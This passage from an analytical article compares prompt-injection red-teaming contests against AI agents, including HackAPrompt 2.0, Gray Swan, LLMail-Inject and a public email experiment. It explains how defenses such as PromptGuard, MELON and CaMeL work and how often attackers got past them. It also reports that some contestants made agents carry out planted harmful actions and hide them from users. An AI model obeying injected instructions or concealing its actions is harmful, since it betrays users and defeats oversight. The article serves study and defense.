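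More than 500 people attacked ten models under pseudonyms. That count treats different reasoning settings of the same model as separate models. The six distinct models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, xAI's Grok 4, and Cohere's Command A Reasoning.

The organizers tested five defenses, each on one pair of tasks that they ran with and without the defense. They did not tell contestants that a defense might be present.

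Spotlighting marks text from outside sources so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, much like the sandwich defense of 2023. PromptGuard, from Meta, and the Protect AI Detector, from a security company, are small separate models that flag likely injections in incoming text. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the user's request probably did not cause it, so MELON attributes it to an injection.

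A summary table in the paper also lists human attacks on Meta SecAlign and on two more filters, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The paper gives detailed success rates only for the five defenses above.

### Every challenge beaten, and some rates of zero

Contestants beat all 40 challenges. That result depends on the best attack anyone found, and the rates per submission look very different. Some examples:

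| Defense | Model | Success rate without defense | Success rate with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| Spotlighting | Grok 4 | 10.9% | 2.7% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 11.1% | 0.4% |
| MELON | GPT-5, low reasoning | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Protect AI Detector | GPT-5, low or medium reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% |

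In the PromptGuard row, the model with the filter was two and a half times as easy to attack as the model without it, which is surprising because a filter can only block text. Defended models did worse in most of the paper's 30 such comparisons, with a higher attack success rate in 17, a lower rate in 10 and the same rate in 3.

As with the Pliny track's rates, the likely explanation is that different people attacked the two versions, and some tried far more often than others. Contestants may also have practiced on the undefended version first, and anyone with a working text had a reason to resubmit it in ever shorter forms.

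The automated search allows a fairer comparison because the same attacker faced the same scenarios each time. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 100% of scenarios without a defense and 94% with PromptGuard, and it beat GPT-5 mini in 75% with or without PromptGuard. PromptGuard therefore did very little to stop the attacks, but it did not make them more successful.

MELON did better, with the lower rate in five of its six comparisons. At the rates in the table, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded about once in 9 submissions without MELON and once in 250 with it. Differences between contestants could explain some of that drop, but it is so large that MELON probably did slow people down. Contestants still found 69 successful attacks on MELON, and the search beat it in 89% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro. MELON also made the agent less useful, reducing the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the same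 model completed from 74% to 58%.

GPT-5's rate of 0.0% seems to contradict the claim that contestants beat every challenge. Rounding could explain it, since one success in more than 2,000 submissions rounds to 0.0%. The two results may also use different definitions of success. In the main text, Nasr and colleagues count attacks that completed the attacker's task, whether or not the agent also completed the user's, while the contest's own check required both. Another possibility is that a challenge could cover several models, since the tables contain 60 combinations of scenario, model and defense setting, but there were only 40 challenges. If beating any one of those models was enough, nobody may have hijacked GPT-5 in this scenario.

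The choice of model seems to have mattered more than the choice of defense. In every comparison, with or without a defense, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded against either GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini. In the spotlighting scenario, 28.8% of submissions succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with at most 0.5% against undefended GPT-5 mini.

### People against the automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared the contestants with the automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attacked. In the search, one language model writes candidate texts and another rates how close each came to success. Each new round builds on earlier attempts. The search can query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

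The contestants collectively beat all 29 scenarios, and the automated search beat 20 (69%). Only three people attempted every scenario. The best of them beat about 22 (75%), while the other two did worse than the search.

The collective score of 100% is a poor measure of human skill because it counts a scenario as beaten if any contestant beat it, and hundreds of people may have tried. The search had only one run per scenario. For example, if a single run had a 30% chance of beating a hard scenario, ten independent runs would have a 97% chance of beating it at least once.

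Nasr and colleagues raise this objection themselves and expect that running the search several times would improve its results significantly, because they vary a lot between runs. They also acknowledge that people put more effort into some scenarios than others, which makes even the individual scores hard to compare. Averaging over all contestants would not solve the problem, because many were beginners or sent the same kind of attack repeatedly.

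For someone defending a public product, though, the collective score may be the relevant one, because anyone can attack the product and only one attacker has to succeed. The contestants also broke the nine scenarios that the automated search could not, so a developer who relied on that search alone would have wrongly judged all nine secure. Nasr and colleagues recommend testing with people as well as automated attacks. They would also tell the human attackers about any defense in place, which would make the test harder for the defense than this contest was.

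### Defenses the contest left out

The contest used only five pairs of tasks, one for each defense, so a difference between two defenses could be due to the tasks rather than the defenses. MELON, for example, did well on one pair of tasks in the simulated office, but an attacker with a different aim might have found it easier or harder to beat.

A more important gap is the absence of designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so a planted instruction cannot add new actions. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of the automated search because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The contest's five defenses did not include CaMeL either.

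Although this seems a strong argument for CaMeL, they reply that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful. For instance, an agent asked to read an email and do what it requests cannot plan the work before reading the email. They suggest testing these designs on such tasks, where the right action depends partly on the untrusted text.

Five of the paper's authors, including Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had also worked on CaMeL, which the team did not attack as it did other people's defenses. However, the 12 defenses that the team broke included StruQ, which team member Chawin Sitawarin had helped to create.

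The contest is therefore good evidence against relying on a model to resist hostile text it reads, even with extra instructions or a filter, but it doesn't show that every possible defense fails. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters because they are easy to add and they stop unsophisticated attacks. More broadly, they argue that a test can show that a defense is broken but can never prove that it is secure.

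### The "largest" competition

Learn Prompting had promoted HackAPrompt 2.0 as the largest competition of its kind, and Gray Swan's earlier contest on AI agents is a good test of that claim. Gray Swan's contest ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with a prize pool of $171,800, according to the company's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reported nearly 2,000 participants and more than 62,000 successful attacks, about 3.4% of the 1.8 million attacks that Zou and colleagues collected.

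Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest is another useful comparison. MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) gives figures for the contest's first phase.

| Contest | People | Attempts | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, all contests | Over 30,000 claimed | No total published | Over $100,000 claimed |
| HackAPrompt's agent contest | Over 500 | No total published | $20,000 |
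| Gray Swan, March and April 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | 1.8 million | $171,800 |
| LLMail-Inject, first phase | 621 | 370,724 | $10,000 |

Learn Prompting made the claim in January 2025, citing the $100,000 in prizes, before Gray Swan's contest had started. By the time HackAPrompt 2.0 launched in May, Gray Swan's contest had finished with a larger prize pool. Only the unsupported $500,000 figure would have put HackAPrompt 2.0 ahead.

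HackAPrompt 2.0 may still have been the largest by number of participants. Its claimed total is vague, but it is about 15 times Gray Swan's. The agent contest on its own was fairly small.

### Results on newer models

Gray Swan's contest on indirect prompt injection, whose results came out in March 2026, had 464 participants, 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. It was harder to win than HackAPrompt in one respect, because participants also had to make the agent hide the harmful action from the user. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

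Those are rates per attempt, including attempts that contestants never sent for judging. Across all models, 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts succeeded (3.2%), but contestants sent only 67,634 attempts to the judges, and 12.8% of those succeeded. HackAPrompt's rates for its agent contest are shares of submissions, so they can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's 0.5% and 8.5%.

The differences between models were large, and more capable models were not reliably safer, although within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family the attack success rate fell from 1.3% for the smallest model to 0.5% for the largest. CAISI, the US government center that helped with the analysis, reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks that worked on the most robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. In Dziemian (2026),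 *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

Dziemian argues that even 0.5% is too high for agents that read thousands of outside texts a day. That overstates the danger a little, because the 0.5% applies to deliberate attacks and most emails are not attacks. But if each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, a persistent attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 attempts. Real attackers would probably need more, because Gray Swan's contestants could see the conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to cause.

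A software developer's experiment went much better for the defender. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, invited the public to email an assistant named Fiu and try to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, with a few lines of instructions against prompt injection. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. If the emails had been independent attempts of equal quality, the true success rate would very likely be below 0.05%.

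They were not, as Irarrázaval acknowledges. Fiu was instructed not to reply, because answering everyone would have cost too much, so attackers could learn almost nothing from a failed attempt, while HackAPrompt's contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and adjust. After about 500 emails, Fiu also inferred that it was probably part of a security exercise. It initially read emails in batches, and obvious attacks led it to treat everything after them as suspicious until Irarrázaval changed the setup.

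Attacks can succeed much more often when the attacker gets feedback. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a test in which an AI attacker sees the defender's answers and changes its approach over several rounds. When they scored only the opening attempt, the success rate was between 0% and 1%. An experiment like Fiu's, in which few people could learn from their failures, resembles that opening attempt more than the full test.

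Defenses also still have the weakness that Nasr and colleagues found. In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that attack success rates that are near zero on fixed tests rise sharply once an attacker can adapt to the defense. They attribute this partly to defenses that learn to recognize particular attack patterns instead of checking whether an instruction is related to the user's task.

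These results do not cover the leading models of late 2026, which may well be harder to hijack. Irarrázaval was "considerably more optimistic" about prompt injection afterward, but still would not trust an agent with unlimited permissions.
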